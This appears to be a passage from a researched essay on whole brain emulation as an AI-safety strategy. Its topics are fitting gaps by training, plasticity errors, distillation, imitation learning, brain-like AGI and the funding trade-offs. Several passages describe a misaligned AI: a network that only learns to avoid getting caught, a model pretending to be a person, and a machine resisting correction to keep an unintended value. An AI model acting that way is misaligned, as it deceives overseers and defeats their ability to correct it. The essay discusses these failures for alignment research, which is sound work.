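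For networks that perform a particular task, the wiring often failed to determine the neurons' activity, but recordings from a small subset of them could remove the ambiguity. Modellers might therefore be able to predict activity across a brain without recording every neuron.

But this result depends on the student having the correct wiring and the same kinds of parts as the teacher. A brain model that left out neuropeptides, for example, might fit the recordings by giving some synapses the wrong strengths to compensate. If modellers have partial recordings but no wiring diagram, a fitted network can reproduce the recorded neurons' activity through a different mechanism.

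Training has filled the gaps well for at least one animal, the fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the motion-detecting model of fly vision mentioned earlier. They took the wiring from measurements, then trained the model on the task to set the properties of the neurons and the strength of each synapse. They didn't train it on recordings of the neurons, so its accurate predictions of neural activity came from the wiring and the task.

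Lappalainen and colleagues also found that this approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains, plausibly because sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do the task. But they knew what task this part of the fly's brain performs, and they could check their answer against earlier experiments. Nobody can write down the task that makes the doctor refuse to lie, and few recordings would show whether a model refused for the same reasons she does.

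### Filling gaps with trained parts

Some kinds of fitting are much riskier than others. Shiu's fly model has only one adjustable constant, and a simple curve fitted to measurements of one neuron in a dish is similarly limited. In both cases, the set of candidates is too narrow to include a competent system with the wrong aims.

The risk grows as the fitted part becomes more flexible and the data provide less information specifically about that part. At the extreme, developers who don't understand how some part of the brain works could replace it with a neural network, then train the whole model until it talks, remembers and works well. This satisfies all three conditions for the inner alignment problem, at least for the part they trained.

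Some critics of emulation research argue that every gap filled this way weakens the case for trusting the result. A search for parts that make the model work will usually find ones that work differently from the person's, because there are many more of them. It is also easier to reward a model for being useful than for being good or being like a particular person. Training could therefore make the model much more capable but hardly any more like the doctor.

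A model could behave exactly like the doctor in a 30-second test even if its learning rule differs from hers, because over so short a time nearly everything it does depends on wiring copied from her brain. If nobody knows how her synapses change with experience, the developers might train a substitute learning rule to be about as effective as a human one. By the end of the first day, the model would have formed some memories and habits that she would not have formed. After a year, it might be a competent general intelligence with her voice and childhood memories, but with values shaped in large part by the substitute rule.

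A copy probably doesn't need every detail of the brain. Nobody expects to simulate each molecule in a cell membrane, for example, and much of the brain's chemistry may matter only because it keeps the cells alive. If so, modellers can ignore most of the molecules and will have fewer gaps to fill. But they still have to know which details are safe to leave out, and if they decide by checking whether the simpler model behaves properly, they are relying on behaviour again.

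Another reply is that modellers could study one neuron, or one small block of cortex, very thoroughly and reuse the model across the brain. They would then have far fewer models to fit than the billions otherwise needed, and could have far more data for each. But any mistake would also be repeated billions of times. Random errors in individual neurons might partly cancel out, while an error in the shared model would push them all the same way.

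Keeping the trained parts close to biology seems to help. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard artificial networks with networks that had spiking neurons and realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these biological features improved predictions of what would happen when experimenters disturbed the circuit, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice. Others did not, so biological realism doesn't guarantee better predictions.

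A badly fitted parameter is more likely to leave the copy confused, forgetful or short-tempered than to make it scheme in secret. This is a kind of brain damage and is often easy to notice. The danger is greatest when the trained part can learn or plan, and the part that learns is also the hardest to measure.

### When the copy learns by slightly wrong rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* groups neural processes by speed. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for this are well established, according to the memo. Short-term changes in synapses last up to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in their strength take minutes to hours, and the growth and removal of synapses takes days to weeks. Researchers understand each process less well than the faster one before it, because it depends on more complicated molecular machinery.

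Most existing models avoid the slower stages by keeping synapse strengths fixed. According to the memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It couldn't form new memories, so it couldn't follow a long argument or learn from a mistake. Developers could prevent its values from drifting by restarting it every minute. But a copy of the doctor that never remembers more than the last minute would be of little use for research, and today's language models can already do much of what it could.

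A useful emulation therefore needs plasticity rules. To measure them directly, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days, which they can't do with imaging that destroys the brain. The memo considers three ways around this:

- Researchers could infer the rules from coarse measurements of living brains. The memo is very sceptical of this, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons and many different rules would give the same average.
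- They could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their molecular state. Neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough.
- They could simulate the molecules in a synapse and derive the rules from that. With current methods, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

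Only the first of these resembles fitting to behaviour. The other two involve studying the mechanism directly, so they are less vulnerable to the inner alignment problem if the results carry over to a whole brain.

Small mistakes in the rules could matter a lot. The memo cites common drugs and conditions that change the brain's chemistry without rewiring it. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, make it harder to form memories. Sleep loss badly disrupts the process that makes memories last, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

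The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be coherent, but would diverge from the original much as a person might after long-term use of a drug. It would be recognizable, but its emotional responses and personality would be different. Larger errors might push the copy into states that no living brain can reach. Elsewhere the memo suggests the result could be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

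These comparisons support the conclusion only indirectly. The effects of benzodiazepines show that a modest chemical change across the whole brain can alter someone's character and memory while leaving their speech fluent. A fitting error in a rule shared by every synapse would be a similar brain-wide change. But benzodiazepines also strengthen fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effects don't show that plasticity rules in particular are fragile.

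A short test could easily miss it. Suppose an error in the rules makes each day's disappointments reduce the doctor's trust in her patients by 0.2% more than they should. After a week her trust is about 1.4% too low, which nobody would notice. After a year it is

1 − 0.998³⁶⁵ ≈ 52%

too low, and she might now treat her patients as liars. The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the error. Real brains have processes that pull neural activity back towards its normal level, and a copy that reproduced them might drift less. Those processes are more rules that modellers would have to get right.

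### Training a cheaper network to match the emulation

Even the owners of a perfect emulation would have a reason to train another network, because reproducing every neuron and synapse takes an enormous amount of computing. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's useful work could be done with roughly a thousandth as much. To get some of that saving, they could distil the emulation, which means training a smaller network to give the same outputs.

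How well this works depends on what the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could replace one region at a time and train each replacement on the spikes that pass in and out of it. If they can use only what the emulated person says and does, they have far less information. A person talking produces two or three words a second, while the brain's 86 billion neurons would produce 86 billion spikes in that time if each fired once.

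According to the memo, distillation might capture a person's next few seconds at a reasonable cost, but it is much less certain to capture how their beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. To collect data on that, developers might have to run the full emulation through years of subjective experience. This would be slow and expensive, and a serious moral matter if the emulation is a person.

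The main safety argument for emulation also no longer applies after distillation, because developers would select the smaller network by its behaviour. The network might learn the doctor's honesty or only how to avoid getting caught, and nobody could tell which by inspecting it.

Developers would have one advantage here over ordinary training, because the full emulation can supply the right answer for any situation they think of. If they suspect the network has learned the wrong lesson, they can stage a case where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour and see what the doctor's copy does. This is like being able to put the coin anywhere in the level, but somebody still has to think of moving it. The region-by-region method is safer than training on behaviour alone, because each replacement has a narrower job and developers can test it inside an otherwise faithful copy.

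### Imitating a person who hasn't been scanned

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a way to get something like an emulation without scanning a brain. Developers would train a network to predict what a living person will do next, in the hope that the easiest way to predict her is to simulate her. Once trained, the network could act in her place and run faster than she does.

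Wyeth takes seriously an objection he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a network to an alien actress playing a human role. To play someone well, she has to be cleverer than they are, and she may have aims of her own. The technical reason she has to be cleverer is that predicting a person can be harder than simulating one.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the doctor will accept a new job. A simulation of her only has to make the decision, and it will accept about 60% of the time. But training scores a predictor on its probabilities, so the predictor needs to output the 60% figure. Estimating that figure to within roughly five percentage points by running a simulation repeatedly would take about 100 runs. Training will favour a network that works out the odds more efficiently, and that network might be a learned optimizer more capable than the doctor.

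Wyeth's answer is to make her behaviour nearly certain by giving the network detailed recordings of her brain and body, as well as a description of the situation. If the recordings show that she is about to say yes, the probability of a yes is close to 100%, and a single run of a good simulation is enough. The network would then gain nothing from being cleverer than she is.

That creates another problem, because a network given the latest recordings could just detect a decision she had already made. So developers would gradually make the recordings older, perhaps starting with a delay of a tenth of a second, then a second, then a minute. To keep predicting well, the network would have to work out what her brain did during the delay. Wyeth also insists on training the network from scratch, since a large existing model might already be smarter than the person and merely pretend to be her.

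#### Keeping the rest of the world out

The essay identifies one condition as its biggest obstacle. The information given to the network has to screen off the outside world, which means that

P( next action | inputs, rest of the world ) = P( next action | inputs )

In other words, once the network has its inputs, knowing anything else about the world wouldn't help it predict what she does next.

This condition fails if the doctor's phone is about to ring. The network would do better by predicting the call, and to do that it might model her colleagues, the hospital and the news. Training would then reward understanding the wider world instead of reproducing one person, and the cleverer alien actress would have an advantage again.

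Developers could add the call to the inputs as it happens, but the older the brain recordings get, the more they would have to add. With recordings an hour old, the network would need everything the doctor had seen, heard and felt during that hour, including what she had eaten and whether she was coming down with a cold. Wyeth accepts that this requires a very carefully constructed environment and doesn't know how hard it would be to build. A person who spent months in such an environment might also show little of how she behaves outside it.

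A more immediate difficulty is that researchers can record individual neurons only in tiny areas of a human brain. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the network would therefore have no data on most of the person's brain state, and that nobody knows how much extra data on her behaviour would make up for this. Any gap that remains leaves her actions uncertain, which the recordings were meant to prevent.

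#### Whether imitation escapes the problem

Wyeth claims that some safe method of imitation should exist, though he doesn't claim that ordinary imitation is safe. He cites an argument by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that ordinary imitation probably poses no threat to human survival, but he suspects that imitation with very large networks would still run into inner alignment problems. He thinks finding a safe method is a fairly conventional problem of getting networks to generalize, and so less confusing than alignment in general. A commenter replied that generalizing to unfamiliar situations is notoriously difficult and that many people have already worked on it. Wyeth thinks both the practice and the theory are improving quickly.

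The method does improve the odds. Brain recordings rule out many networks that would imitate the doctor's words without her reasons, just as recordings from a few neurons narrowed the choice for Beiran and Litwin-Kumar. A network trained from scratch also probably wouldn't start out much more capable than she is, so developers might survive a failure and try again. But gradient descent would still have put the goal somewhere in the weights, and people could check it only by watching the network's behaviour. Imitation therefore doesn't avoid the inner alignment problem the way a faithful scan might.

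Imitation doesn't avoid the difficulty with plasticity either. The doctor keeps learning, so the network has to imitate how she learns as well as what she does. Wyeth says that running the copy for long would require a good theory of how such learning generalizes.

One commenter suggested letting an AI build a general model of the world and then extracting the part that represents the person. This would use everything the AI knew about psychology and physics, but someone would have to find the person among the model's unlabelled numbers, which is the same difficulty as finding the diamonds.

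Other shortcuts lose most of the protection. Another commenter described a project that creates "sideloads" of people by giving a language model a very long prompt about someone's life, and found the results surprisingly good. Wyeth replied that even training a language model further was unlikely to produce a copy that generalized properly, and that prompting would be worse. A sideload is a simulation, like the model trained on a diary, and the language model running it would still have whatever goals it had before.

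### Testing a copy over months

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two common ways to test an emulation. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings not used to build it, or put it in a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests to include responses to deliberate disturbances, and note that the field has no agreed standard. None of this shows how to test whether a copy of a person will still have her values in six months.

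Researchers could not compare the copy with the person herself, because scanning her brain would have killed her. Even if she had survived, she and her copy would have had different experiences since the scan, and a difference in their values could come from those experiences as easily as from a bad plasticity rule. To interpret the difference, researchers would have to know how far two accurate copies normally diverge.

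Animal experiments could provide some of that knowledge, though they couldn't show whether a human copy would stay honest. Researchers could train a large group of genetically similar mice, scan some of them, and let the others live for several more months. They could run the emulated mice for the same length of time in a virtual version of the same cage, then compare how much each group had learned and forgotten. They could then scan the surviving mice to see whether their wiring had changed as it had in the emulations. According to the memo, people probably differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their plasticity rules, so researchers might be able to reuse rules that passed tests in many brains.

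For a human volunteer, the most informative tests would probably involve disturbances, because these can distinguish models that otherwise look the same. Before the scan, researchers could record how the doctor responds to a sedative, how a night without sleep affects her memory, and how quickly she learns a new skill over several weeks. They could then repeat all three tests with the copy. A copy that learned too fast or did not respond to the sedative would be flawed, even if its conversation was perfect.

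Testers can't skip to the later months. Six months of experience takes six months to run at normal speed and about five weeks at five times that speed. Running more copies gives testers more trials, but doesn't make any of the trials longer.

Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. If a copy never lies in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it lies less than about 3/n of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a lie. Copies of the same saved state will tend to make the same choice when faced with the same temptation, so the trials would have to use 3,000 different temptations. Each would also have to come after the copy had lived long enough for its values to change.

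## Whether emulation research would produce neuromorphic AGI first

Most of the research that could produce a faithful copy of the doctor would also help developers who want to build AI without copying anyone. Once neuroscientists know how brains learn, a developer could build a machine that learns the same way. This would be neuromorphic AGI, general AI built on principles learned from the brain. (Some authors call it brain-like AGI. Engineers also use "neuromorphic" in a different sense, for chips that imitate neurons.) Such a machine might learn as well as the doctor does but have none of her honesty.

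Anyone who wants to speed up emulation therefore has to consider whether emulation, neuromorphic AGI or de novo AGI would come first. De novo AGI is designed or trained without copying the brain, as today's large models are.

### How a brain-like learner gets its goals

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns about the world using roughly the same algorithm throughout. The other, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, holds the innate drives and supplies the rewards that guide the first part's learning. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialized jobs, such as tracking loneliness.

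A developer of neuromorphic AGI could copy the learning algorithm and write a reward function in place of the drives. People could read that function, as they can read an explicit utility function. But the machine would choose its plans using a learned value function instead, because a plan that nobody has carried out hasn't earned any reward yet. The value function estimates how good each plan would be, and the machine learns it from past rewards.

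Byrnes describes the inner alignment problem for a brain-like learner as the gap between its value function and its reward function, and the outer problem as the gap between the reward function and what the developers want.

Suppose a hospital robot earns a reward r of 1 whenever a patient recovers. Patients who recover also thank it. The robot values a plan by the formula

V = a × recovery + b × thanks

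where it records a recovery as 1 and thanks, which are more vivid, as 2. Both weights start at zero. After each case, every weight changes in proportion to the error, r − V, multiplied by the number recorded for that feature. The weight on thanks therefore grows twice as fast. Learning stops when a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, because V is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, which matches the reward exactly.

| Plan | Recovery | Thanks | Learned value | Actual reward |
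|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Cure a patient who will never thank anyone | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Give a pleasant treatment that does nothing | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the robot has to choose between the last two plans, it will give the useless treatment. The reward function is correct and anyone can read it, but the robot has learned to care mostly about gratitude.

A brain-like learner does have one advantage over the CoinRun agent because it keeps learning. The useless treatment brings no reward, so the error is −0.8 and the weight on thanks falls. After enough negative errors like this, the robot would value only recovery. But it has to make the mistakes first, and a powerful system could make one that nobody can undo.

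A capable machine might also anticipate the correction. Someone who has never smoked may refuse a cigarette because she expects to enjoy it and doesn't want to become a smoker. She acts on her present values by turning down a reward that would change them. This is sensible in her case, but the machine could use the same reasoning to protect a value its developers never intended.

All three conditions for the inner alignment problem therefore hold. The learning algorithm could produce many different value functions, reward selects among them based only on the machine's behavior, and the trained network would be no easier to interpret than any other large network.

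### Whether it would be the least safe kind of AGI

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous of the three kinds. Eth (2017) agrees in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* and explains the ranking with two opposing effects of making a design more like the brain.

Because brains are messy, a system that borrows more from the brain is harder to align with whatever values its designers choose. But a close enough copy already has compassion and other human values. Eth thinks this second effect appears only near a complete copy. Safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve as similarity to the brain increases. It starts at a middling level for de novo AGI, falls as designs become more brain-like, then rises above where it started once the design is an emulation.

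The messiness argument has weakened since then. Eth counted both extensions of machine learning and abstract utility maximizers such as AIXI as de novo AGI, and a utility maximizer would be tidier than a brain. But the de novo systems that companies have built are huge trained networks whose goals nobody can read. It isn't obvious that a brain-like learner with a short reward function would be messier than those.

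Jilk and colleagues took the opposite view of neuromorphic AGI in 2017. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they prefer it to other designs because people already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. Although reasoning about a machine as if it were human is usually a mistake, they think it is appropriate, even crucial, for a machine that imitates the essential computations of human thought. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument that people should base their expectations of AGI much more on the intelligence of humans and other animals.

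Their most interesting suggestion is that human cognitive abilities may not be able to develop without drives that promote social interaction. If that is right, a developer who left those drives out would get a machine that never became very capable, so any neuromorphic AGI capable enough to worry about would have some interest in people. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the social drives without any commercial loss.

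Language models are some evidence against the suggestion. They became good at a wide range of intellectual work without innate social drives. They did learn from text written by people who had those drives, but a brain-like learner could learn from the same text.

Developers could include social drives on purpose, an approach Byrnes calls "social-instinct AGI". The machine would have innate drives like ours, so it would form moral intuitions like ours and apply them to new situations in a human way. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to transplant such drives into an AGI's source code and shows how indirect their effects can be. For example, a child might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children she admires do, or because she loves the films and that love has become part of her self-image. According to the essay,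 the second route is an important reason why some people want to find out the truth and share it, a trait developers may want in an AGI.

One of Jilk's co-authors no longer thinks that human-like design is enough, for two reasons. The first is that social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a neuromorphic AGI probably won't have them. The second is that even people who have these instincts aren't reliably good outside the societies that restrain them, as slavery and genocide show. The second reason also applies to emulations, but the first doesn't, because a faithful scan copies the instincts whether or not anyone understands them.

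Bostrom and Eth were probably right that a neuromorphic AGI would be less safe than a good emulation. It is much harder to say whether it would be less safe than de novo AGI, and that comparison matters for anyone deciding whether to fund emulation.

### Why the two projects share their research

Eth sets out what each kind of AGI requires.

| Technology | De novo AGI | Neuromorphic AGI | Emulation |
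|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Essential | Essential | Essential, and probably more of it |
| AI research | Essential | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Neuroscience | Not required | Essential, mainly for principles | Essential, mainly for details |
| Nanoscale probes in living brains | Not required | Helpful | Probably essential |

The columns for neuromorphic AGI and emulation are very similar, but emulation needs more of almost everything. To copy the doctor, for example, modellers need the right plasticity rules for every kind of synapse that affects her character. A developer of neuromorphic AGI needs only one learning rule that works well, and can invent an algorithm for anything neuroscientists haven't explained. A map of cortical wiring gives an emulation project a small part of what it needs, while a developer might only want the general pattern.

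Bostrom thought emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation, one with a distorted and only partly human mind. He expected crude emulations to become possible before faithful ones. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarizes the worry that people who try to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead.

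Recent critics of emulation research make the same point using partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or aspect of the brain that fall short of a person and needn't talk or think. A model that simulated one neuron very accurately over a long period would count if it captured something that makes human brains powerful.

The critics argue that partial emulations will come first because some parts of the problem are much easier than others. Small brains are easier to map than large ones, fast processes are easier to model than slow ones, and some regions are much easier to reach than others. Partial models of worms, fish and flies already exist. There would be nothing to misuse until the end if engineers spent 95% of the project building a scanner that produced no data and then got all the data at once, but neuroscience has never worked that way.

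If researchers then filled the gaps in a partial emulation by training, they would also show other developers how to do the same.

One sceptic at the time doubted that neuromorphic AGI would come first and compared neurons to transistors. A working transistor doesn't help much in designing an intelligent machine, so a working model of a neuron might not either. The reply was that evolution has already optimized neurons for producing intelligence, and that every brain is an example of how to connect them. This seems right, but researchers have known the complete wiring of a worm for forty years and still have no general theory of how worms learn.

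Eth's remedy is to speed up the development of nanoscale probes that could record inside synapses throughout a living brain, the one technology that emulation needs much more than neuromorphic AGI does. He recommends probes because he doubts that scanning dead tissue could ever supply enough detail. They would also help neuromorphic AGI, but he argues that they might still reduce the chance of neuromorphic AGI coming first.

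Emulation and neuromorphic AGI rely on the same science, so they would probably arrive close together. If emulation is two years behind neuromorphic AGI, and probes speed it up by three years relative to neuromorphic AGI, emulation arrives first. Probes might also speed up neuromorphic AGI by three years relative to de novo AGI, but if the gap between those two is fifteen years, their order doesn't change. The argument therefore works only if the brain-based routes are ahead. If de novo AGI is fifteen years ahead of both, as its present lead suggests it might be, the probes don't affect which kind comes first.

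### The workshop of 2011

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a conference called the Singularity Summit in 2009. Salamon reports that in an informal poll of workshop participants there, the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit considered whether humanity should speed up the technologies that lead to emulation. They used expert elicitation, in which experts estimate probabilities and work towards a collective judgment. The participants estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, including cases where its developers had designed it to be friendly. They also expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation.

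The group advised against speeding up emulation. The other considerations were balanced, but pushing on emulation would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, and the participants thought an earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely. The workshop's report called this a best guess from an elicitation with many shortcomings.

By one account, everyone at the workshops held after the summit wished that emulation could come before AGI, but they didn't see how to develop it without producing neuromorphic AI on the way. Their doubts had little to do with distrust of emulations.

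A reader of the report pointed out that an argument from timing counts equally against speeding up de novo AI. The institute agreed and said it had already recommended against doing so. The same reader thought some branches of emulation research might contribute little to neuromorphic AI and so be safe to support. The workshop hadn't ruled this out, and Byrnes has since defended roughly this position for brain mapping.

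The 14% estimate should carry little weight as a forecast because it is the opinion of a small group, formed before anyone had built a large language model. Two participants in the online discussion of the report were much more pessimistic. But the workshop identified the quantities that a funding decision depends on.

Others have since returned to the idea. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, mentions a later workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most valuable of those approaches and also the least feasible. The review also finds flaws in each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting emulations to be safe. The Foresight Institute (2023), which supports research on emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward. The workshop set three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, the effort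 must be able to speed emulation up significantly, and the speed-up must not create other risks. The last condition might fail because the effort could lead to neuromorphic AGI.

### When funding emulation would help

Suppose a funder can make emulation more likely to come first, but only by supporting research that also helps neuromorphic AGI. In the illustration below, the 14% comes from the workshop and the other numbers are invented.

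| Which kind comes first | Without funding | With funding | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 2% | 4% | x |
| Neuromorphic AGI | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| De novo AGI | 88% | 78% | 14% |

The overall chance of a good outcome without the funding is

0.02x + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.88 × 0.14) = 0.02x + 0.1332

and with it

0.04x + (0.18 × 0.10) + (0.78 × 0.14) = 0.04x + 0.1272

The funding helps if 0.02x is greater than 0.006, so x must be above 30%. Here, doubling the chance that emulation comes first makes things worse unless emulation is more than twice as likely as de novo AGI to end well.

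This happens because for every extra case in which emulation comes first, there are four extra cases in which neuromorphic AGI does. Each of those four costs 4 percentage points, the difference between 14% and 10%. Emulation therefore has to be 16 points better than de novo AGI to make up for them. In general the condition is

x > d + k(d − n)

where d and n are the chances of a good outcome after de novo and neuromorphic AGI, and k is the number of extra neuromorphic cases for each extra emulation.

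| Chance after neuromorphic AGI (n) | Extra neuromorphic cases per emulation (k) | Emulation must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 30% |
| 10% | 1 | 18% |
| 2% | 4 | 62% |
| 14% | 4 | 14% |
| 18% | 4 | No minimum |

The last three rows show how much the case for funding emulation depends on the disagreement between Bostrom and Jilk. If neuromorphic AGI is far more dangerous than de novo AGI, hardly any emulation project is worth funding. If it is slightly safer, as Jilk and colleagues would expect, the spillover people worry about is a benefit. Because opinions differ this much, the formula is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for deciding what to fund.

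The value of x is also hard to estimate. Bostrom points out that de novo AGI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so a world with emulations would still have to get through a second transition, the arrival of de novo AGI. If the first transition goes well 80% of the time, an overall chance of 30% requires the second to go well 30% ÷ 80% = 37.5% of the time. That is nearly three times the 14% for people without emulations.

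Bostrom and Eth give reasons emulations might improve those odds. The second transition should be less explosive, since the emulations would already be numerous and fast. Emulations could also supply human judgments for AI training, and do so much faster than biological people can. Eth thinks that if a team of very able emulated researchers couldn't build a safe AGI, biological people would be even less likely to manage it.

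Eth also draws on the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* predicts that emulated workers would mostly be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. But Hanson also expects fierce economic competition, and Eth accepts that this could lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries. Nearly tripling the odds seems possible with good management but unlikely otherwise.

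The calculation leaves out timing, which was the deciding consideration in 2011. If x is 50%, the funding raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.4 points, from 14.3% to 14.7%. But if it also made de novo AGI arrive early enough to reduce the chance that de novo AGI goes well from 14% to 13.5%, the loss would be 0.78 × 0.5, or about 0.4 points, cancelling the gain.

A modest programme probably wouldn't have much effect. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. If another year of preparation were worth 2 percentage points, a day would be worth about 0.005 percentage points. But $100 million also wouldn't shift ten percentage points of probability between the competing technologies. Averages like this can also mislead, because a single discovery about how the cortex learns might matter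 far more than $100 million of ordinary imaging.

### The dispute over partial success

The recent critics of emulation research accept that a true human emulation would be extremely useful, and think its dangers would probably be worth accepting. They object to the stages before it, because they think solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, even though solving nearly all of it would be great. Large scientific projects usually advance slowly or stall, so the critics expect an emulation project to do harm by default if it makes much progress.

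A single, well-funded project could avoid this by keeping its results secret until it had a complete emulation. The critics doubt that a group could keep its results secret for the many years this would take, and the project would have to do without help from the rest of neuroscience.

Another approach is to emulate animals first and work up to humans. One supporter argued that a faithful emulation of a mouse would never become superintelligent, however long it ran. The critics worried instead that somebody else could make the model of its cortex many times larger and train the result as a general learner. They think this would be even easier with a monkey or a chimpanzee.

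The same person suggested that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. In their strongest argument, the critics reply that there isn't much reason to build an emulation unless a copied person could do something important that the companies' AIs can't. But in that case, researchers will have put the missing ability into a computer some time before the copy is complete, and the companies can take it and train it for their own purposes.

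This dilemma may be avoidable, since people's trust in an emulation could make it worth having even if it had no ability that other AIs lack. A copy of the doctor that reviewed an AI's plans only as well as a language model would still be valuable if everyone knew it was honest. A partial emulation would then contain little that a company wanted. But this defence works only if emulations have a modest role, and the plan to have them design safe AGI gives them a much larger one.

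The critics allow for two exceptions. A model that copied only the brain's electrical activity, with no learning, might be useful and fairly easy to build. Or another group, such as Flourish, might work out the brain's dangerous algorithms before anyone had turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then reveal little that was new and could reasonably race to finish.

The Foresight Institute funds the kind of work that worries the critics. According to *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), the institute gives $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safe, and runs a $1 million prize to speed up low-fidelity (partial) emulations. How much harm such an emulation could do depends largely on whether it learns. Byrnes thinks one that couldn't work out anything new would be no cause for concern, since language models already apply existing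 knowledge very well.

#### Mapping the circuits of innate drives

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities first. He disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which he considers one of the most promising things anyone could do for alignment.

His argument depends on the division between the learning part of the brain and the Steering Subsystem. A developer needs to understand the cortex to build a powerful brain-like learner. To make it kind, the developer would also need to know how the Steering Subsystem produces compassion and other social drives. He estimates that neuroscientists carefully characterize about ten more of the Steering Subsystem's neuron groups each year. If there are 3,000 groups, finishing at that rate would take 300 years. A connectome alone wouldn't reveal which cells produce compassion,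 but it would show researchers which groups to study first.

The map would also cover the cortex, which the critics fear. Byrnes replies that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a small laboratory can learn about it from a small sample. Researchers have already done this in thousands of studies. A map of the whole brain would add little to what they know about a single cortical column, but a great deal to what they know about the Steering Subsystem, where nearly every cell group is different.

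He also isn't worried that somebody could run the map without understanding it. He points out that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time, although running the game's logic is trivial. He thinks anyone who wanted to use the cortex's algorithm would have to understand it first.

The critic Byrnes was debating conceded that connectomics might be safer than other kinds of emulation research, but doubted that it would help much. He suspected that research on drives is safe because it avoids the central questions about how intelligence works, including how a mind's values hold up when it reflects on itself and changes. If so, the research won't explain what values are, and a developer couldn't rely on it to build an AI that stays kind. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high, because each generation hands the world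 to its children without proof of what they will value, and relies on them to have good dispositions.

The critic also distrusts the argument that a line of research will help safety a lot and capabilities only a little. Researchers have often made this argument, and he thinks the results have been bad. Byrnes agrees about the record but says people should still judge each new case on its merits. Byrnes thinks researchers should publish work that developers can do without. Nobody needs a good reward function to build AGI, which is why few people study how to design one, and he thinks that work won't get done unless people concerned with safety do it.

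Much of the remaining disagreement is about when AGI will arrive and whether it can be delayed. The critic thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably. As a rough example, he wouldn't shorten a 30-year delay to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, and sees little hope of a long worldwide pause in basic research.

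That view creates a difficulty for Byrnes's proposal, because on his own estimate AGI could easily come before a human connectome was any use. He hopes for a basic one in about 2040, or 2050 or later if funding is poor, and researchers would then need years to make sense of it. He answers that this is a reason to start early, and that if AGI took longer, the data would still help anyone working on alignment later.

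Mapping only the Steering Subsystem would avoid much of the argument that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AGI first, because it would leave out most of the cortex, whose learning algorithm the critics want to keep obscure. It would probably also be quicker. But it would contribute much less to emulating a person, since most of what a person has learned is in the part left out.

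## Whether emulations could arrive in time to matter

Emulations could help people through the arrival of AGI only if they existed by then or soon afterwards. People on both sides of the funding dispute take this possibility seriously, but most forecasts have AGI arriving well before emulations.

### Comparing the dates

According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, predicted a median date of 2064 for whole brain emulation. That forecast is now mostly of historical interest. Based on newer scanning and tracing methods, Schons suggested in 2026 that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

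Schons calls these figures optimistic. They depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, which he expects to take three to eight years. He says the human model could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. To bring a human wiring diagram down to even $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, a ten-thousandth of the current price per neuron for small animals.

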